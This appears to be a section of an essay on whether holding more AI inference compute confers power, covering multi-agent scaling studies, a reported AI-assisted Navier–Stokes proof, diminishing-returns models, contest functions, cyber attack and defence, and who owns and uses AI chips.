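With a budget of 100,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000 per agent, a single agent has 98,000 tokens for thinking, while ten agents that talk for five rounds have 1,600 each per turn. *PACE* cites a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela in which single agents answered questions at least as well as groups of debating agents when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

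*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) draws on a large industrial study by Kim and colleagues, which found diminishing and sometimes negative returns from teams when a single agent was already strong. The agents could share the same weaknesses, and simply combining their answers could make errors worse. A coordinator can also read only a limited amount. If it has room for a million tokens and each agent sends a 1,000-token report, it can take in reports from at most a thousand agents. Adding more agents requires shorter reports or more layers of coordinators.

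Teams of agents are hard to compare fairly with a single agent. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so counting all tokens equally would have penalised teams mainly for reading the same instructions many times. The full test limits only what agents write, including their messages to one another, and has each team share one budget. The earlier study it follows up matched budgets only on average, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and its centrally led teams took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Limiting written tokens makes sense for comparing methods, but reading also uses a chip owner's compute.

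Another possible measure is the number of tokens each agent uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies how this number changes as a software team grows, and looks for the team size beyond which adding an agent no longer reduces it. Token use per agent can fall without the team producing better software.

These comparisons mostly concern the best way to use a fixed compute budget, while the hardware objection is about rivals whose budgets are very different. Even if a team wastes half its tokens on coordination, its owner may be able to give it a thousand times as many as a rival's single agent gets. The research on teams shows that one can't expect a thousand times as many agents to make a thousand times the progress on one problem, but it gives little idea of how much progress to expect.

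### Mathematics in 2026

The largest public example of a team of agents comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof showed that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth outside force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

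OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used its compute. The company assigned separate groups of agents to different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others trying to prove that they can break down. It also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found that these equations can break down even without an outside force.

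OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a better version of the model during the run. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

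The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably used far more tokens for reasoning than for communicating. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which is about as many every ten minutes as the whole Navier–Stokes run used. The run was enormous for a mathematics department but small for OpenAI. Many companies and every large government could have afforded it, but they did not have the model because, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, it was not available to the public.

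Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were working on the same questions in a small team, with much help from AI. In September they released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, called this "a remarkable achievement" and said it extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they released a proof of the same for Euler. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that both proofs made heavy use of AI and have versions in Lean.

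OpenAI's success does not establish that ten thousand agents can solve what people can't, nor does Buckmaster and Alpöge's establish that a clever pair can do without them. OpenAI did not report running the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so we don't know how many it needed. It also changed the model and the instructions along the way. The Euler result came from about a hundredth as many agents, but on a different problem.

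Buckmaster and Alpöge were only two people, but they may have used a lot of compute. Tao doesn't say how much. Alpöge is also not an ordinary user. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) reports that Alpöge used internal Claude models at Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That proof came out on the same day as the two on fluids.

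A dispute over credit makes the comparison harder still. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that it began after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. If Buckmaster is right, other people's ideas account for some of what looks like a return to compute. Even on OpenAI's account, a rumour that somebody had succeeded helped it decide where to use its compute.

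OpenAI's next large project in mathematics spread the work across many more problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*, in October 2026, that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch, the project produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. A rival with the same model and 1% of the compute could have tried about 40 problems and, if it had chosen them at random, could have expected progress on three or four.

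This is the use of compute where results grow nearly in proportion to the amount used, and mathematics has plenty of open problems left. A poorer rival could still narrow the gap by choosing its 40 problems well. The results also have to be checked. In November 2026, the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, which left roughly 400 for people to read. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

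### The case that large budgets lose their advantage

The strongest argument against the second premise is that returns to compute fall so fast that the biggest spenders will eventually gain little from their extra spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes this case with a mathematical model of two developers. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on training every year. The other also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective.

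They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Their formula for the loss L of a model trained with C operations is:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is never wholly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that limit. The rich developer approaches the limit faster, but the poor one approaches it too, and both have less left to gain as they get closer.

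With these figures, the rich developer's lead peaks at roughly 0.2 units of loss after about 3.3 years, when it is spending 70 times as much as the other developer. After ten years it is spending about 340,000 times as much, but its lead is less than half its peak. With an older estimate of how fast loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years, but the gap still closes eventually.

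Gundlach and colleagues treat users of existing models separately from developers who train their own. They imagine a user who can pay one cent per million tokens, and assume that falling costs let this user run a model nine times larger each year until the user can afford the best model and the gap is zero. As some evidence for this, they compare the best models overall with those that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and find that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, have converged. They caution that the data are sparse and that newer training methods might not follow the same pattern.

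This second model measures the quality of a single answer. Its equations include the price per token but not the number of tokens a user buys. If one user buys a million tokens a day from the best AI model and another buys a trillion, the equations still give a gap of zero between them. Mandated access aims at this kind of equality, so the second model describes what happens when such access succeeds. It can't show whether a user with a million times as many tokens gets more done.

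MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, concludes that the more an organisation scales up inference compute, "the less extra performance it ultimately receives". This is a fair account of how the research treats longer reasoning. It uses an earlier model in which inference can substitute for training, so both have the same diminishing returns. But an organisation can also use the compute to do more separate tasks, which the argument does not cover.

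Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the original paper, later made the argument more precise. They proved that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, such as a success rate over repeated attempts, which can't exceed 100%, the performance gap between a large and a small compute budget eventually disappears, even if the large budget grows exponentially faster. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap disappears only when performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

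The right measure depends on what people want. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a bigger model adds little once the success rate nears 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, and keeps benefiting from bigger models. So the same data can show the gap closing for the first engineer and widening for the second.

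If a problem can be solved with enough attempts, a party with a hundred times as many chips can make those attempts sooner. At the rates of price decline described earlier, which range from halving each year to falling 13-fold each year, the poorer party could afford the same attempts roughly two to seven years after the richer one. A clinic waiting for a better diagnosis may lose only that time, but a company that discovers a drug first can patent it.

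Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens when one party's inference budget grows exponentially and it uses the extra compute to do more tasks, with the same amount of inference on each. They leave the answer to future research, because it depends on economics and will probably vary between fields. The number of tasks completed grows in direct proportion to compute, far faster than the logarithm of a logarithm, so by their theorem the gap in tasks completed never closes. But the total value of those tasks may have a limit. If a business has only a thousand jobs worth doing, a rival gains nothing from being able to do a million, and the smaller party catches up once it has enough compute for a thousand. If each new task remains worth doing, the larger party stays ahead for as long as it has more chips.

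## When more AI output wins a contest for power

The third premise is that better results win contests against others who resist. Each side's power depends on its output relative to its rival's, so it matters how much a given lead improves the odds of winning. Economists have studied this for armies, lawsuits and lobbying campaigns, and in their formulas the effect of a lead varies greatly with the kind of contest.

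### Two formulas for winning

A contest function turns the efforts of rivals into each one's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock popularised the best-known one in 1980, in work on how interest groups compete for favours from governments. If one side puts in effort x and the other y, then:

chance that the first side wins = x^r ÷ (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r sets how strongly effort affects the outcome. *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, interprets r as a measure of noise. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins, however small its lead. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning.

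| Lead in effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A tenfold lead therefore leaves the weaker side with almost one chance in four if r is 0.5, but only one in a hundred if r is 2.

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them:

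chance that the first side wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference form suits conflicts where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that makes no effort still has some chance under the difference form, but under the ratio form it loses everything to any opponent who makes some effort.

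The two forms also give different results when everyone's AI output grows. Suppose one side produces 10 units and the other 1, with k = 0.1. The difference form gives the larger side a 71% chance of winning. If both sides produce ten times as much, the gap grows from 9 units to 90 and the larger side becomes almost certain to win. The ratio form with r = 1 gives the larger side a 91% chance in both cases. Cheaper inference leaves the ratio between two chip owners' output unchanged, so it may either leave their relative power unchanged or shift it heavily towards the larger owner.

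Under the difference form, one side may also give up without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side does best by spending about 66. The second does best by spending nothing, which still leaves it with a 6.7% share. Similarly, an owner with more compute could get its way because its opponents choose not to compete.

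Jia and colleagues treat effort in these formulas as the output of a production process, such as the advertisements that a company makes with its budget. For AI, the process turns compute into useful work. If output grows as compute to the power a, then a side with compute X produces X^a. The contest formula raises that output to the power r, which gives X^(r × a), so the effective exponent for compute is r × a.

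With r = 1 and a = 0.5, a side with ten times the compute wins 76% of the time instead of 91%. With a = 0.1, even a side with ten thousand times the compute wins about 72% of the time. So if results improve slowly with compute, the weaker side keeps a real chance, unless the contest magnifies small differences. With r = 3 and a = 0.5, for example, the effective exponent is 1.5 and a side with ten times the compute wins 97% of the time.

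Measuring r is hard because researchers can rarely observe effort directly. Jia and colleagues also report that the leading formulas are practically indistinguishable when fitted to data. The percentages in this section are therefore worked examples, not forecasts for a particular lawsuit or war.

### Board games between players with unequal compute

Games allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control how much compute each player has and run as many matches as they like. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing against itself, using different amounts of compute and boards from three by three to nine by nine. He then played snapshots of them against one another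 in about 700 million matches.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised playing strength by about 500 points of Elo, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Jones wrote that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. The 500-point slope implies slightly more, 70%, because doubling compute adds about 150 points. This corresponds to an r of about 1.25 in Tullock's formula, and a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 95% of the time.

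Jones compared his result with a toy model that he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute gives a player a larger pool of strategies, but Jones said his evidence was too thin to treat the similarity as more than a coincidence.

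He measured training compute, while the rivals in the hardware objection share a trained model and differ only in how much they can run it. But he also varied how far the players searched ahead during a game, which is a form of inference. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. At that ratio, a player that searches twice as much as its opponent should win about 68% of games, so inference was nearly as valuable as training.

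The advantage lasted only while the players could still improve. Jones's system could reach perfect play on the nine-by-nine board in under three hours on a single gaming graphics card, and two perfect players are evenly matched no matter how many chips each has.

Later work found the same pattern in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grew as a power of compute, with similar exponents, as long as compute was the limiting factor. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) connects this to Jones's result by explaining that Elo points that rise with the logarithm of compute are equivalent to a power law in Bradley–Terry strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which is Tullock's formula with compute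 as the effort. But all these games have fixed rules and only two players, neither of whom can find allies.

### Coalitions

Suppose one company holds 40% of the world's inference compute and ten others hold 6% each. If output is proportional to compute and r is 1, the large company beats any one of the others 87% of the time (40 ÷ 46). If the ten combine their 60%, the large company wins 40% of the time.

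Taking on the ten others one at a time would not help the company much. Its chance of winning ten contests in a row at 87% each is about 25%. If it took over each loser's chips before the next contest, its chance of beating all ten would be 40/46 × 46/52 × 52/58 and so on up to 94/100, or 40%, the same as against all ten at once.

Combining matters more when r is higher. In a contest with many sides, each side's chance of winning is its x^r divided by the sum of x^r over all sides. With r = 2, the large company wins 82% of the time in a free-for-all among all eleven, but only 31% of the time against the other ten combined. With r = 1, it wins 40% of the time in both cases, so combining doesn't reduce its chance and only ensures that one of the allies' shared aims prevails when it loses.

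These figures assume that the allies commit all their compute. If each contributes only a third, the coalition has 20% and the large company wins two-thirds of the time. The ten have to contribute two-thirds of their chips to reach even odds, and each would prefer that the others contribute. Jia and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people put less effort into a contest as members of a group than when playing alone. In *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, Hausken analyses groups whose members also fight one another over their group's winnings. He finds that free-riding is more severe when the prize has a fixed size than when each new member adds to what the group can share.

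Allies also need a way to divide the work. Ten companies can easily search different parts of a program for flaws, since they need only share the results. To run a single team of agents across their data centers, they would need common software and enough trust to exchange confidential material. Each ally must also control its own chips, because a company that rents them from the 40% holder may lose them when the contest begins. A coalition also takes time to negotiate, while a single owner can start at once.

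A country can order its companies to pool their compute instead of relying on them to agree. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, but that the most compute-rich American company had only about 15%. In the group's AI 2027 scenario, China brings chips worth 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. This reduces a five-to-one national lead to at most two to one between the competing projects. With r = 1, the American side's chance of winning falls from 83% to between 60% and 67%.

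### Attack and defence in cyberspace

The formulas so far treat both sides alike, but an attacker and a defender do different jobs, and the balance between them can change as both invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side finds a random selection. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. The expected number is:

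usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When neither side searches much, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an attacker can rush through gaps in a thinly held border until the defender has enough troops to close them.

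At the bottom of the table, a tenfold lead in effort gives no advantage. A hospital with a small budget could therefore be safe from a far richer attacker, provided it can afford to find nearly every flaw in its own systems. That is a demanding standard, since one unrepaired flaw may be enough to let an attacker in. The model also leaves out new flaws introduced during the contest, but most organisations change their software all the time.

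Equal access to models may help defenders here. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought this might happen more often with highly optimised tools than with human searchers. Two sides running the same AI model would presumably find even more of the same flaws.

Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that can invest in finding flaws, in faster repair, or in both. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the extra investment into repair. Compared with investing only in finding flaws, this plan cuts expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units. An organisation that needs a week to approve each software update gains little from using more AI to find flaws.

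Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much attackers gain from extra compute. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated leading models' time horizons using tasks they complete 80% of the time rather than half. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened these horizons from about 2 hours to 14.

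Getting seven times the task length from twenty times the compute implies an a of about 0.65. If task length were the output that counted in a contest with r = 1, the side with ten times the compute would win about 82% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because AISI gave its models fixed tasks and nobody was defending against the models. AISI also found that newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones, so a may be rising.

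At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, these attempts cost about $10 each on average. A small criminal group can afford thousands of them, so its lack of a data center will rarely stop it from attacking any one victim thoroughly. But a state with a hundred thousand times the budget can attack every victim thoroughly, or spend far more on the few that are hardest to break into.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools gave attackers no new abilities, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also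 noisy and easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

So attackers with modest compute were succeeding because their victims had neglected basic precautions. Large technology companies had far more compute than the criminals, but this didn't help the victims because nobody was using it to protect them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which is that heavy investment favours the defender only if the defender invests. Zuckerberg's hope that defenders will get more intelligence from the same models also depends on defenders investing.

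Defenders who invest in finding flaws are finding them quickly. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so it is unclear whether this brings Linux close to the bottom row of the table.

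The finding that AI gives attackers no new abilities may not last. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, in which it had planted no flaw.

Other fields may favour the attacker at any level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Heim, Pilz and Nicholas Brown, gives the example of toxic agents. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. In such a field, a government with most of the world's chips could still lose to a small group with only a few chips.

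### Lawsuits and lobbying

In a lawsuit, it is usually easier to find evidence for a true claim than for a false one. Jia and colleagues describe a version of Tullock's formula that allows for this by giving extra weight to one side's effort. Suppose the poorer side is right and its effort gets four times the weight. With r = 1, a rival with ten times its effort wins 71% of the time, compared with 91% with equal weights. With r = 0.5, the rival wins only 44% of the time, so the poorer side is more likely to win.

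The judge's standard of proof can matter even more. Jia and colleagues discuss a model in which a judge starts with an opinion, weighs both sides' evidence and finds for the plaintiff if the probability of guilt passes a threshold. If both sides know the judge's starting opinion and the threshold, chance plays no role. The plaintiff wins once its evidence is strong enough relative to the defendant's, and evidence beyond that point adds nothing. The richer side then needs enough compute to reach that point, and the poorer side needs enough to prevent it.

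Legal work may also have a low a, because copies have no reliable way to check a draft brief. AISI found a similar problem with HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But extra copies do help a larger party search a million documents for one damaging email, because a copy can recognise the email when it finds it.

AI can multiply only some of the effort that goes into lobbying. Jia and colleagues count both the time lobbyists spend with politicians and the work of organising popular campaigns as effort. Ten thousand copies of a model can write to every voter in a district in a week, but they can't give a minister more time for meetings. If ministers respond to meetings more than to letters, a lead in compute gives a much smaller lead in influence.

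In both settings, somebody also writes the rules. A court that limits each side to fifty pages stops the richer side from submitting a thousand, though its fifty may still be better. Jia and colleagues describe work which finds that organisers who want to maximise the contestants' total effort should favour the weaker ones, because a side with no hope of winning stops trying and its opponent can then relax. Few legislatures would write a law for that purpose, but they could use the same kind of handicap to offset a lead in compute.

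### Research and compounding leads

Research contests can reward a lead in compute even when extra compute barely improves the results. Jia and colleagues describe a proof by Baye and Hoppe that Tullock's formula with r = 1 applies to a contest in which each company runs some number of independent experiments and the one with the best idea gets a patent. If one company runs ten experiments and its rival runs one, each of the eleven is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first company wins ten times out of eleven.

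The larger company's best idea may be only slightly better than its rival's, and each further experiment improves it by less and less on average, but the patent goes to the best idea whatever the margin. Diminishing returns from extra experiments therefore don't protect the poorer side in a contest that gives the whole prize to the winner.

In AI research, the winner also gets better AI, which it can use in the next round. Suppose one company starts with ten times its rival's compute. Its research triples the output of each of its chips every year, while the rival, which runs fewer experiments, only doubles the output of its own. The lead in total output grows from 10 to 1 to about 34 to 1 after three years and about 76 to 1 after five. With r = 1, the smaller company's chance of winning a contest falls from 9% to a little over 1% over those five years.

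The larger company can extend its lead only if it keeps its discoveries to itself. AI Futures Project calls such secrets "leaky", because companies hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's products and papers. If both companies end up with the same methods, the lead stays at ten to one.

Extra researchers, human or artificial, also have to wait for experiments to run. AI Futures Project modelled a company whose AI gives it a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast. If progress scaled with the number of researchers raised to a fixed power, that power would be about 0.47. But the delay comes from a shortage of chips for experiments, and the shortage is worse for a company with fewer chips. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers and give each of them more to do.

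### The national version

Lennart Heim applied a similar argument to countries in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought this mattered less than people feared. He compared AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many at once or supply a large market. A country with fewer chips can still train a good model, because one training run uses only a fraction of its chips, but it can support fewer companies and deploy AI less widely.

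Heim described AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on compute. With "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China", the United States could use proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. The gains would build up and strengthen what he called the underlying factors of national power.

The figure of ten does not match the accompanying chart, which gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. The AI Futures Project's estimates give a ratio of five. The discrepancy hardly affects the odds in a single contest with r = 1, where the side with a tenfold lead wins 91% of the time, compared with 87% for a 6.4-fold lead and 83% for a fivefold lead. It matters more for the size of the workforce. If China could run 10 million virtual employees, the United States could run 100 million with a tenfold lead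 and 64 million with a 6.4-fold lead.

Heim's argument is strongest for economic growth, where the output of many separate companies adds up. It is weaker for a direct contest between governments, because most American chips belong to private companies that use them to serve their own customers. A president cannot put 64 million virtual employees to work on a naval blockade without legal authority or the companies' consent.

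### What AI output has to pass through

A navy needs ships as well as plans, and running more copies of a model doesn't by itself produce ships. Jia and colleagues treat military strength as the output of many kinds of labour and arms, so AI work would be one input among several. Suppose strength equals compute to the power 0.3 times factory capacity to the power 0.7. A country with ten times its rival's compute but half its factory capacity would then be only about 1.2 times as strong, and with r = 1 it would win 55% of the time. The exponents are invented, but for any plausible values a shortage of factories cancels much of a lead in compute. AI could eventually help to build more factories, but construction takes years and the rival can see it happening.

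Law can prevent a lead in AI output from giving an advantage. A company whose AI designs the best medicine still needs a regulator's approval to sell it, and running more copies of the AI cannot shorten a two-year trial to a week. These limits hold only as long as people enforce them. A party that can capture the regulator or defy the courts is in a different contest, with a different r.

The need for human consent also limits what more AI output can achieve. A voter who has received a thousand messages from one campaign is unlikely to give the next one much attention, and has only one vote. A would-be ruler with millions of copies of a model still needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run ministries, and they can refuse. Their refusal matters less once AI can run the ministries and machines can do the soldiers' work. Someone with more compute can then run more copies and needs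 the consent of fewer people.

One good answer is enough to settle some contests. If a dispute over a will turns on a single document and both sides' copies find it, the side with ten thousand copies has no advantage over the side with ten. The two sides are like Jones's players once both have reached perfect play. More copies do help when the first side to find the answer wins, as with a patent or an unrepaired software flaw. Even if both sides could find the answer, the one with more copies will usually find it first. A compute-rich owner that can choose its contests would therefore do best to pursue patents and unrepaired flaws and avoid disputes that a single document can settle.

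## Who holds inference compute and who decides its use

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more AI chips than any other laboratory, but it owned almost none of them. It rented them, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in renting out AI chips. The hardware objection's fourth premise is that the owners of the most chips can use them for their own ends, but these owners had rented their chips to OpenAI. Whether the premise holds depends on who owns the chips, who uses them, and which of these parties can stop the others.

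### Chips owned and chips used

Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centers and usually rent out much of their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around five million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had roughly a tenth and no cloud business, so the other four, which rent out chips, had about 60%. Goodman's figure of more than 70% for those four is therefore too high, at least for the end of 2025.

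Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures count a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that provides it. They also simplify ownership, because outside investors co-own some data centers, and technology companies have pledged others as security for loans.

A list of those who use compute looks quite different from a list of those who hold it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories used for research, training and inference combined.

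| Laboratory | Compute used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running at the time. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, published models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google owned about three times as many chips as DeepMind used, partly because around half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business.

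A country's share of AI computing power also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's clusters of AI chips, and China 15%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of that year, a figure that leaves out smuggled chips and those they rent abroad. If a Chinese company rents an American company's chips in Malaysia, they count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. Smuggling probably doesn't change China's share much. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but China would need millions to come close to the hyperscalers.

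Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count is a poor guide to compute because a data center may hold anything from a few servers to hundreds of thousands of chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the single campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. A European government with the right to use the best American models would therefore have few places at home to run them on a large scale.

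The gap between developers is wide too. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI thinks developers may be able to make up for a several-fold difference in compute by copying the leaders' ideas or training on their models' output, but probably not a tenfold one. If a law gave the leaders' models to developers with a tenth of the compute, those developers would no longer have to catch up in model quality, but they would still have only a tenth of the chips to run the models on.

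### The forecast that two laboratories will use most of the world's compute

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the use of compute to become far more concentrated. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*), he estimated that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected the two companies to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. His estimates cover the compute they use, including chips that other companies build and rent to them.

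Patel's explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each chip than anyone else can. He puts the usual price of chips that draw a megawatt of power at $10 million to $15 million a year, and says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Somebody who downloads Kimi's weights, rents chips and sells the output can also make a profit at the usual price, but probably not at $40 million. SpaceX, which owns the laboratory that makes the Grok models, has charged Anthropic and Google between $25 million and $40 million a megawatt. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic have the best models, they can outbid everyone else for new chips and use the profits to bid for more.

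If Patel is right, this weakens the protection that published weights offer. The weights are free, but anyone who needs more than a home computer has to rent chips in the same market as Anthropic. A laboratory's success can therefore make it more expensive to run a model that it did not make and cannot withdraw. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

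Patel sells market research, and Latent.Space's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the $200B AI CapEx, Chip Wars* (2026) describes him as an adviser to leading laboratories, hyperscalers, hedge funds and chip companies. He presumably hears about contracts early through this work, but many of his clients also have a financial stake in the growth he predicts. Outsiders can't fully check his numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* notes that SemiAnalysis does not publish its estimates of how many of Amazon's Trainium chips exist.

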